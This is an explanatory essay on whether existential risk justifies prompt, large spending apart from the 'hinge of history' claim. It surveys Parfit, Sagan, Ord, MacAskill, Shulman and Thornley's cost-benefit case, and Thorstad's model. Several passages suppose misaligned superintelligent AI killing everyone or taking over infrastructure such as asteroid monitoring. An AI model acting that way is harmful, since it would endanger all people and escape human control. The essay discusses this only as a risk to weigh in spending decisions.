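# Does severe existential risk justify prompt and large spending even if ours is not the most important time in history?

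## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many people who want governments and donors to do more about existential risk also say that we live at the most important time in history, and they tend to offer this as a reason to act now. But a high enough chance of catastrophe might justify spending a lot of money soon even if this is not the most important time. Moral philosophers and economists disagree about whether it does.

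An everyday case has the same structure. An electrician tells a homeowner that her faulty wiring has a 2 percent chance each year of starting a fire that destroys the house, and offers to repair it for $5,000. The house is worth $300,000, so her expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $6,000 a year, and the repair pays for itself within a year. She has good reason to pay for it even if this is not the most dangerous year the house will ever have. The wiring may have been worse in 1970, and a later owner may face a greater danger.

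The corresponding argument about humanity, the argument from risk alone, is that existential risk gives sufficient reason for prompt and large spending even if ours is not the most important time. Its conclusion combines three claims that need different support: that people should do something about the risk, that they should spend a great deal on it, and that they should do so soon.

People should act on a risk if it is real and some measure would lower it at a tolerable cost. Whether they should spend a lot also depends on how much each additional dollar would lower the risk. If the wiring in a house poses a 2 percent chance of fire and $5,000 would remove nearly all of that danger, the homeowner has no reason to spend $50,000, however frightening the risk may be. A severe risk can therefore call for only modest spending, either because the remedy is cheap or because additional money soon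 stops helping.

Justifying prompt action requires comparing it with waiting. If the price of the repair will drop by $1,000 next year, the homeowner who waits saves $1,000 but bears $6,000 of expected loss. If she waits one week for a much better electrician, her expected loss is about $115, and the delay may well be worth it. Facts about other times matter here, but only for times to which she could postpone the job, so the state of the wiring in 1970 is irrelevant.

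A reason that counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed is called "pro tanto", and it is sufficient if the opposing reasons do not outweigh it. Suppose the homeowner's savings would just cover an operation that her child needs. The risk of fire is still a reason to repair the wiring, but no longer a sufficient one. Hardly anyone denies that existential risk gives us some reason to act, but people disagree about whether that reason is sufficient, given what else the money could do.

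### Severe risk and a special present

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential risks* (Bostrom 2002) applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would count, even if the population stayed as large as ever.

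The definition is imprecise, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys several ways to tighten it. One can judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by how prospects stood beforehand, and in the latter case one can count the loss in expected value or in potential. For the argument from risk alone, it matters more that extinction and lost potential threaten different people. Extinction this century would kill everyone then alive. A permanent stagnation that left today's population in comfort would also be an existential catastrophe, but people alive today would have little to fear from it for themselves.

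Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that the value of our acts depends mainly on their long-run effects. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley base the strong version on the observation that an astronomical number of people could exist in the future and the moral claim that all consequences matter, whenever they happen. Neither premise is specific to the present century. Concern about existential risk also doesn't require longtermism, since someone who cares only about people alive now can still want them not to die in a catastrophe.

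The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a given year or century, given survival until then. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six in *The Precipice* (2020). If, for illustration, the hazard rate were one in six in every century from now on, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of lasting another thousand years, and the catastrophe would come in the sixth century on average.

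To call a risk severe is to claim that its probability is now high and the loss would be enormous. This claim is absolute, so a person could establish it without knowing anything about other centuries. If every century faced the same severe risk, for example, everybody would have cause for alarm even though nobody lived at an unusually dangerous time. The hinge claim (also called the hinge of history hypothesis) is the comparative claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. The influence of a time is how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time instead of investing it.

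How influential a century is doesn't depend only on how dangerous it is. A fairly safe century could be highly influential if it faced a small risk that was very cheap to remove. And if extinction risk were high but nobody could reduce it, that fact would be of historical interest only, as MacAskill notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020).

### How the two ideas came to be joined

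The philosopher Derek Parfit made the hinge claim long before anyone examined it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he called the part of moral theory that deals with future generations the most important part because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the same book, he asked readers to compare world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, as an essay in The New York Review of Books recounts. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second ends human history. This reasoning would apply to a war in any century, so his best-known reason for fearing extinction did not depend on his view about timing.

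By the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit had connected them. "We live during the hinge of history," he wrote, citing the unmatched speed of scientific and technological change and the powers people would soon have to transform themselves and their successors. He thought that if humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy. His practical conclusion, which MacAskill also quotes, was: "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history."

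In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, Parfit went further and suggested that this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe, since there now seemed to be no other intelligent life within view. MacAskill points out that Parfit asserted the hinge claim in print without ever arguing for it. In the talk, however, Parfit does argue that a large asteroid or another disaster could wipe out humanity while everyone lives on one planet, and that the danger will be smaller once people have settled elsewhere.

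The astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) named the dangerous period "the time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot*. He imagined a history that might unfold on many worlds. Life evolves, intelligence appears, and science gives the creatures the power to alter their planet. Some civilisations limit what they do with that power and pass safely through the period, while others perish. Sagan thought that Earth had entered this stage, and wrote that "our leverage on the future is high just now." For the first time, a species could both wipe itself out and travel to other planets, and the same technology had made both possible within a few centuries. Someone who landed at a random moment in Earth's history would have less than one chance in 10 million of hitting those centuries.

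Sagan knew of an objection from J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, who had argued that we should expect to live in the broad middle of our species' lifespan because hardly anyone lives near the beginning or the end. Using only that assumption and the age of the species, Gott calculated that humans would last at least 12 years and at most 8 million, each limit at 97.5 percent confidence. Sagan replied that we know more about ourselves than our age. No earlier generation could destroy the species or leave the planet, and he thought this was a good reason to consider the present unusual.

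In the same chapter, Sagan called for action within decades or even years. The dates he lists arguably justify that urgency better than his remark about leverage does. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered the damage until 1974. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before scientists understood the global consequences of using them. If people tend to discover a technology's dangers decades after inventing it, they have reason to look for dangers early in any century of rapid invention, even if that century is not the most important one.

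Ord's *The Precipice* is the fullest statement of Sagan's picture. Ord dates the dangerous period from the first atomic test in 1945 and expects it to last a few centuries at most, because by then humanity will have learned restraint or destroyed itself. By MacAskill's account, almost two thirds of Ord's one-in-six risk estimate comes from misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI systems that are far more capable than people and have goals that conflict with ours. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Anyone who accepts this hypothesis believes that the present is unusually dangerous, but the hinge claim also requires that people today be unusually well placed to reduce the danger.

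### MacAskill's separation of the two

About six months before Ord's book appeared, William MacAskill, also a philosopher at Oxford, distinguished longtermism from the hinge claim in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, called the two views "very different claims", but said that longtermists generally gave the hinge claim a probability above 10 percent and that many he knew would go above 30. The post drew more than a hundred comments, according to History News Network's *Are We Living at the "Hinge of History"?*, and MacAskill later developed it into a chapter for a volume in Parfit's honour.

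MacAskill gave several reasons why longtermism does not need the hinge claim, even if people at most times in the past could do nothing about the distant future. The stakes are so large that even a 0.1 percent chance of living at the hinge could make long-run effects decisive. It would also be enough for our time to be quite influential, provided that some available acts have lasting good effects. If no such acts were available today, longtermists could still invest so that others could act at a better time.

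These replies defend longtermism, not prompt spending on existential risk, and the possibility of investing even counts against such spending. MacAskill put the probability of the hinge claim at between 0.1 and 1 percent (figures that he said felt "very made-up"), largely because any claim to live at the most influential of so many times has a very low prior probability. Yet he also wrote that he would very much like the world to take much stronger action on extinction risk, even if the probability of extinction is low. These positions are consistent, because one can want the world to do far more and still think that a particular altruist should save their next dollar. His later chapter takes that direction.

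MacAskill defines influence in a way that helps altruists choose between spending now and saving for later. One time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second, provided the recipient spends it on direct work. A definition based on how much a period changes history would not help anyone decide what to do with their money. If a later time is more influential in MacAskill's sense, an altruist has a reason to save for it, apart from any growth in the savings.

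The condition about direct work prevents a trivial answer. Without it, if investments reliably grow, earlier people could always have more effect by investing their money and passing a larger sum to whoever could use it best. Measuring effect per unit of resources can also change how periods compare. More may have happened in the 20th century than in the 17th, but the 17th had about a fifth as many people, so a single altruist might have had more effect then.

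Influence also depends on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the entire future of humanity but has no way of knowing it. That person lives at a pivotal time but has little influence, because he cannot turn resources into expected good. We too might face a grave danger but understand it so poorly that our money would do more good if later people spent it. In MacAskill's example, if you have a 60 percent chance of using a resource well and a later person has an 80 percent chance of using it equally well, you should pass it on, other things being equal.

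The chapter's more exact version of the hinge claim is that we are among the most influential people ever, out of a truly astronomical number who will ever live. If humanity dies out this century, that astronomical number will never exist and the claim is false, so, oddly, anyone certain of imminent extinction would have to reject it. MacAskill suggests that Parfit would have accepted a conditional version, in which we are among the most influential people ever if civilisation survives the next few centuries. He also grants that for practical purposes the comparison can be limited to times to which people today could pass on their resources, since nobody can send money to the past or to a future too remote for any fund to reach.

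Writers take four positions on the argument from risk alone. Some think the interests of people alive today are enough to justify prompt and large spending, because a severe risk of extinction is a risk to those people's lives. Others think the long-run future is enough, since extinction in any century would prevent a vast number of future lives. Defenders of the patient view hold that altruists should mostly invest now, so that later people can do more good with more resources and better knowledge. A fourth group holds that the long-run case works only if risk falls later, because surviving this century secures little if every century after it is just as dangerous.

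## The case from the interests of people alive today

The simplest version of the argument from risk alone appeals to the interests of people alive today, whom a catastrophe might kill. Its only moral assumptions are that death is bad for the people who die and that a government should spend a reasonable amount to protect its citizens from death.

This case doesn't depend on the hinge claim either. That claim compares our time with times that may be centuries away, but nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years. Money that a donor invests for use in 2300 will protect none of them. If the risk over the next few decades is high and someone can lower it at a tolerable cost, people alive today have an interest in that happening soon, even if the 24th century will be far more dangerous. They might still gain from waiting a year or two for a better measure.

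*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) is the most detailed defence of this position. Carl Shulman was an adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Both care about the long-run future, but they argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter.

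### How governments value a lower risk of death

Governments already decide how much to spend on preventing deaths when they regulate car safety or air pollution. Their standard method is cost-benefit analysis. Officials estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent on average, multiply that number by the value of a statistical life (the sum the government assigns to preventing one expected death), and compare the result with the cost of the measure.

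Economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people pay to reduce small risks. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists can ask people what they would pay, or look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra pay they require to do dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

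Suppose a programme would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 2 percent to 1.9 percent. Extinction would kill all of the roughly 330 million Americans, so the programme would prevent about 330,000 American deaths in expectation. At $10 million per life, the benefit is about $3.3 trillion, or $10,000 per American, and the programme passes a cost-benefit test if it costs less than that. The 330,000 figure is an average over a 99.9 percent chance that the programme makes no difference to whether humanity survives and a 0.1 percent chance that it saves everybody.

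Officials also discount benefits that arrive later, because money could earn a return in the meantime and people prefer good things sooner. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, a benefit worth $1 in ten years counts for about 51 cents today. The discounted benefit is N × f × Δp × V ÷ (1 + r)^t, where N is the population, f is the share of it that the catastrophe would kill, Δp is the cut in risk, V is the value of a statistical life, r is the discount rate, and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives.

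### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley consider global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people, including those from which humanity would recover. They focus on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and take most of their risk estimates from others, especially Ord.

Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next 100 years at about 5 percent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000. Shulman and Thornley estimate the chance of full-scale war at around 3 percent, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 11 percent chance of thermonuclear war by 2070. Ord estimates a 3 percent existential risk from engineered pandemics over the century. The median participant at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a 2 percent chance that such a pandemic would cause extinction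 by 2100, and a 10 percent chance that one would kill at least a billion people.

Ord puts the risk from AI at 10 percent, based on a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. In a 2022 survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent probability that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

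If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them for a century is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent. That leaves a 17 percent chance of catastrophe, or 1.85 percent per decade if every decade is equally dangerous. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion of 9 billion people, each American would have a five in nine chance of dying. After allowing for Americans who will die of something else first, Shulman and Thornley conclude that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade. They estimate that this is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

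This case depends little on the present being special, since it assumes that all decades are equally dangerous. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the worst danger from AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, though they think humanity will also be better prepared by then. They also count Ord's whole 10 percent for AI as a risk of mass death, but not every existential catastrophe kills people, so the risk to life from AI may be lower than 10 percent even if Ord is right. On the other hand, they leave out engineered pandemics that kill billions without ending humanity's prospects, and including these would raise the total.

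The measures they propose are mostly unglamorous:

- Against pandemics, the US government would develop better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, improve laboratory safety, and strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. It would also build a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that monitors rivers and wastewater for signs of new pathogens.
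- Against nuclear war, it would take intercontinental missiles off hair-trigger alert, revive arms control treaties, and keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons.
- Against AI disasters, it would fund research on making powerful systems do what people intend, on understanding how they work, and on how to govern them.

Pandemic measures account for more than nine-tenths of the cost. The Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years for biodefence, which Shulman and Thornley double to cover a decade. The observatory would cost about $122 billion to build and run for ten years. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion each for the nuclear and AI measures. The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

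Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole package of measures would lower the risk of global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They defend this figure by imagining a huge collection of worlds that fits our evidence about the world in 2025. If that evidence suggests a 55 percent chance that the next president will be a Democrat, for instance, then 55 percent of the worlds elect one. They claim that in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds the measures would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade. They consider this a low bar, and think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate.

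Cutting the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. At $7 million each, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays all the costs at the start of the decade and the benefit comes only at the end. They discount the benefit at 7 percent, the highest rate that federal guidance requires agencies to use. This reduces it to $646 billion, still well above $400 billion.

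| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point cut, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| 0.1-point cut, $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% discount rate | $412 billion | $1.03 |
| 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

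The second row matters most for the argument from living people's interests. About 80 percent of the years of life that Americans would gain from preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025, so the package passes even if we give later generations no weight. The third row values years of healthy life instead of whole lives, as is common in American health research. Researchers often use $50,000 per year, and at that figure the package as a whole would fail. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no particular justification and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the mid-1990s. They also think many of the individual measures would pass anyway.

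These figures leave out the benefits to other countries and the value of preventing smaller disasters, which is large. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and a pandemic that bad seems to happen about once a century. If the pandemic measures cut the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, they would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they cost. So the largest part of the package may be worth buying without any estimate of the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. This makes the spending easier to defend, but because the spending is partly a response to ordinary pandemics, it shows less about what existential risk alone justifies.

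### Does the longtermist argument justify too much?

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of the calculation because, they say, the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots". That argument assumes that the vast number of people who could live in the future would have good lives on average, and that it is better if more good lives exist. Losing all of those lives would then be an overwhelming moral loss, so people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. If 100 trillion people could live in the future, for example, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million future lives in expectation, and hardly any sacrifice by the present generation would be too great.

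A government that took this seriously could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small risks. It could also build underground colonies whose residents live permanently isolated from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut programmes such as Social Security and much medical care. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place.

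They also think a government loses little by funding only the measures that pass a cost-benefit test, because those include the most effective ways of reducing existential risk, and each further measure reduces it by less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research could halve the first probability, and an observatory could halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second after the first would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

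The basic test would miss what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. The main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. It would save few of the people now alive, so it does badly on a count of expected deaths. Shulman and Thornley propose including altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice has already done something similar, counting what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would each pay $5 a year for the long-run future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

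Longtermists can try to raise that $5 by persuading people. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which the share of respondents who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23 to 50 percent when the researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences. But Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to not pushing governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. Otherwise, they think, the public may fear that longtermists would sacrifice the present generation if they had the power, and may refuse to cooperate even on measures that benefit everyone.

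Ord disagreed with parts of this in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. He denied that concern for the future has to demand too much of the present generation. People with many different moral views can regard extinction as especially bad. Someone who values the partnership between generations, for example, may feel a particular duty not to break a chain of 10,000 generations, without thinking that the present one must give up everything to prevent it. Ord argued that believing people matter equally whenever they live does not commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice, just as believing that foreigners matter equally does not. In *The Precipice*, his long-term target was for the world to spend perhaps 1 percent of its output on existential risk.

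He also doubted that cost-benefit language would persuade many people. It carries some weight with civil servants who must apply official tests, but it bores many voters and politicians and repels some. Leaders may also appeal to moral ideals that the public has not yet accepted, as they did when they ended slavery.

Thornley conceded that some longtermist arguments do not overshoot, and he had no objection to using them to win support. He and Shulman were proposing a rule for deciding which measures to fund, whatever reasons people give for them in public. He objected that the other arguments do not help a government decide how much risk reduction to demand for each billion dollars. Ord replied that the two sides were not too far apart.

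Thornley is right that a government needs some such threshold. But if extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, the cost-benefit threshold is too strict, even though it is easy to calculate. It seems best to treat it as setting a minimum. People who care only about those now alive should support at least the measures that pass it, and people who also care about future generations have reason to support more.

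### Agreement from critics of longtermism

Some critics of longtermism also accept that existential risk is urgent. Lundgren and Kudlek (2024), in *What we owe (to) the present*, argue against strong longtermism and doubt that considering the far future changes what we should do. *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?*, a forum summary of their article by Tristan D (2024), gives two of their examples. People could know that abolishing slavery was right without considering its effects thousands of years later. Likewise, people can see that avoiding existential risks is important by considering only the present and the next few generations. Lundgren confirmed in the comments that he and Kudlek meant that people can do good things for the far future, but don't need to think about it to know that those things are good.

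Ord replied there that this is no objection to longtermism. Even if people with ordinary moral views should have been working to prevent extinction all along, he argued, they almost always neglected it until longtermists brought it up. Another commenter, JackM, argued that if existential risk is about as important as other problems when we consider only the near term, it should get some money, but if the far future makes it many times more important, it should come well ahead of them. So Lundgren and Kudlek may be right that we can see the risk is urgent without considering the far future, but the far future still makes a big difference to how much people should spend.

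### Weak points in the calculation

Ord was sympathetic to the claim that concern for living people is enough to warrant substantial government spending, but he did not think Shulman and Thornley had quite established it. Their argument depends heavily on the assumed cut in risk, which they support with a thought experiment rather than measurements. On their most cautious assumptions, the $400 billion package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. With the Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of a statistical life and a 3 percent discount rate, 1 in 4,000 would be enough. Those are small reductions, but nobody can tell whether a set of vaccines, treaties and research grants would lower the risk by 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Shulman and Thornley note that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures.

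The severity of the risk matters here, although it doesn't appear in the formula. If the risk of global catastrophe this decade is 1.85 percent, the package needs to remove only about a twentieth of it to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the package would have to remove all of it. A high estimate of the risk makes the assumed reduction more believable, but it doesn't show that the proposed measures work.

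Thornley responded to the uncertainty by arguing that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This is a fair point, since refusing to guess amounts to treating the benefit as zero. But it is hard to know whether such an estimate is unbiased, particularly when it comes from people who already favour the spending.

Ord also pointed out that the authors evaluate the measures as a package, whereas a government can buy them separately. A package that returns $1.60 per dollar on average could contain some measures that return $5 and others that return 20 cents, and the government should fund only those that return more than they cost. He expected a programme justified in this way to be notably smaller than $400 billion. Thornley replied that with more realistic assumptions each measure would plausibly be worth its cost. The authors added the more favourable estimate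 in the table's last row in response to such comments.

The argument is weaker for smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and Ord thought its government valued a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the same package would be worth about one twenty-fifth as much to Britain. A package that returned $20 per dollar to the United States would return only 80 cents per dollar to Britain if Britain paid the whole cost. Countries can solve this by sharing the cost. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion measure that is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when everyone would gain.

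A value derived from small individual risks may also not apply to the death of everyone. The size of the change is not much of a problem in this case. A cut of 0.055 percentage points over a decade is about 1 in 18,000 per year, comparable to the risks people weigh when choosing a job or buying a smoke alarm. The cost is about $1,200 per American, or $120 a year. The method would fail for a large change. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans would be worth $3,300 trillion, more than 100 times what the country produces in a year, so Americans could not pay that much even to escape certain death.

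A more serious difference is that in an extinction everyone dies together. Someone who takes a dangerous job for higher pay can expect their children and friends to go on living if they die. Many people would presumably pay more to prevent a disaster that also killed everyone they loved, in which case the usual value is too low. Shulman and Thornley also suggest a higher value because dying in a nuclear winter seems more unpleasant than dying in an accident. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended valuing the prevention of cancer deaths more highly than that of accidental deaths because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Still, wages and purchases don't directly measure what people would pay to avoid dying along with everyone else, so any adjustment is a guess.

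Living people may also have something to gain from a dangerous technology. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that accepting a high risk from AI could be in the interests of existing people, considered alone. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it would cure ageing. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if x, the chance that it kills everyone, satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 percent. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually for no more than a few years.

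This means that a long delay in developing AI could be against the interests of people alive today, even if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction. It doesn't count against paying for safety research, which would help them get the benefits of AI with less danger. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse this narrow perspective all things considered, and a commenter objected that people alive today also want the world not to end. The case from present interests is simpler for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which would extend hardly anyone's life.

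Finally, a measure can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor use of money, because a government with a limited budget cannot fund every measure that passes a cost-benefit test. If $400 billion would return $1.60 per dollar when spent on preventing catastrophes and $3 per dollar when spent on preventing heart disease, the government should start with heart disease. Shulman and Thornley claim that their package would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental regulations, but that comparison covers only some of the things a government buys. A donor who can spend abroad also has other options, including health charities in poor countries.

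## The case from the long-run future, and whether it needs risk to fall later

Many people who work on existential risk think preventing extinction is worth far more than the lives it would save immediately, because so many people could live later if humanity survives.

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom assumed, conservatively in his view, that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. If each person lives for a hundred years, that makes 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves one person from malaria. Saving 100 million people at that price would cost $500 billion.

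Greaves and MacAskill (2021) gave a range of similar estimates, which the philosopher David Thorstad compares with Bostrom's in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion people in each century, 10^14 people are still to come. If it settles the Milky Way, the number could reach 10^36. Greaves and MacAskill also suggested that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Even on the lowest estimate, 10^14 people, the spending would save a billion lives in expectation, at $1 per life.

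These calculations don't depend on the present century being special. Someone living in 1500 or 2500 could reason the same way and reach nearly the same figures. The risk doesn't have to be high, as long as people can reduce it slightly. So the long-run future seems to justify prompt and large spending whether or not the hinge claim is true.

### MacAskill's three reasons

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill gave three reasons for separating longtermism from the claim that ours is the most influential time. Only one of them gives much help to the argument that existential risk alone justifies prompt and large spending. Another, the option of investing for a later time, supports saving the money instead.

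Even a small chance of living at the hinge could be enough. Suppose an act would do a million times as much good as ordinary charity if this is the hinge, and no good otherwise. Someone who gives the hinge claim a 0.1 percent chance should still value the act at a thousand times ordinary charity. People can reason this way without believing the hinge claim, as long as they think it might be true.

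For the long-run case, it would be enough for our time to be relatively influential. Even if ours were only the thousandth most influential century, it could still offer ways to do lasting good. But MacAskill warned against retreating to the claim that our time is one of the most influential. Before we consider any evidence, our century is only ten times as likely to be in the top ten as to be first.

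The hard part is finding acts whose effects last. Preventing a catastrophe has a lasting effect only if another doesn't soon follow. MacAskill made this point in the same post, writing that if extinction risk stays high indefinitely, the future is "not huge in expectation" and the grounds for strong longtermism no longer hold.

### What surviving this century is worth

Thorstad works out the consequences in detail using a simple model, which he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He presents it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and in a later version, *High risk, low reward*, to challenge the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value.

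Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the risk in each century of a catastrophe that ends humanity. Both stay the same forever. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of getting through this century, a chance of (1 − r)² of getting through the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 percent, the future is worth four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

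Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. If humanity survives this century, it gains the century and everything that follows, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The programme raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is fr × v/r, or fv.

The value of a given proportional cut in this century's risk does not depend on how large the risk is. If r is 20 percent, a 10 percent cut raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth 5 centuries, so the cut is worth 0.1v. If r is 2 percent, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the cut is still worth 0.1v. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of human life.

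A tenth of a century amounts to ten more years of life for everyone on Earth, which is a lot, but far less than Bostrom's calculation suggests. Bostrom multiplied a small cut in risk by all the lives of the next billion years. That gives the right answer only if humanity will almost certainly escape every other catastrophe after escaping one. Thorstad points out that for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to be below about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

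Halving a risk of 20 percent is presumably harder than halving one of 2 percent, so it may seem fairer to compare equal cuts in percentage points. But on that comparison, the case for reducing risk is even weaker if the risk is high. A cut of one point is worth 0.05v if the risk in every century is 20 percent, and 0.5v if it is 2 percent. Thorstad concludes that people who publish alarming estimates of existential risk may have been undermining their own case. He grants that small risks may be harder to reduce, which would weaken this conclusion.

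He also applies the reasoning to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They supposed that spending $250 billion would remove 1 percent of the risk of a biological catastrophe that ends humanity, and that humanity otherwise had 10^16 years of life ahead of it. They estimated the risk in three ways. The highest estimate implied a cost of between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved, and the two lower ones implied between $18 and $1,600.

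Thorstad changes two assumptions. He adds other existential risks, which brings the total to 20 percent per century, and he assumes the spending reduces biological risk in this century only. The cost per year of life rises to between $250 and $1,000 with the highest estimate of biological risk, and to between $35,000 and $3.1 million with the lower ones. The best health charities save a year of life for about $100, so a donor would do better to give to them. A government that pays tens of thousands of dollars per year of life would still find the spending good value at $1,000, but not at $3.1 million.

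Other risks can sharply reduce the value of even a very reliable precaution. In a forum discussion started by Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, the economist Philip Trammell argued that Greaves and MacAskill had already answered some of Thorstad's other objections. Greaves and MacAskill claimed that a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long run as a donation to GiveWell's top charity does in the short run. The commenter David T replied that this claim looks much weaker if AI poses a large near-term risk. If AI either kills everyone or takes over asteroid monitoring after thirty years, the telescopes protect only those thirty years.

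### Centuries that grow or shrink in value

The result so far assumes every century is worth the same. Later centuries might hold more people with better lives, and Thorstad calculates how much this would matter. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the cut is worth 4.5v. If it grows with the cube, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5v.

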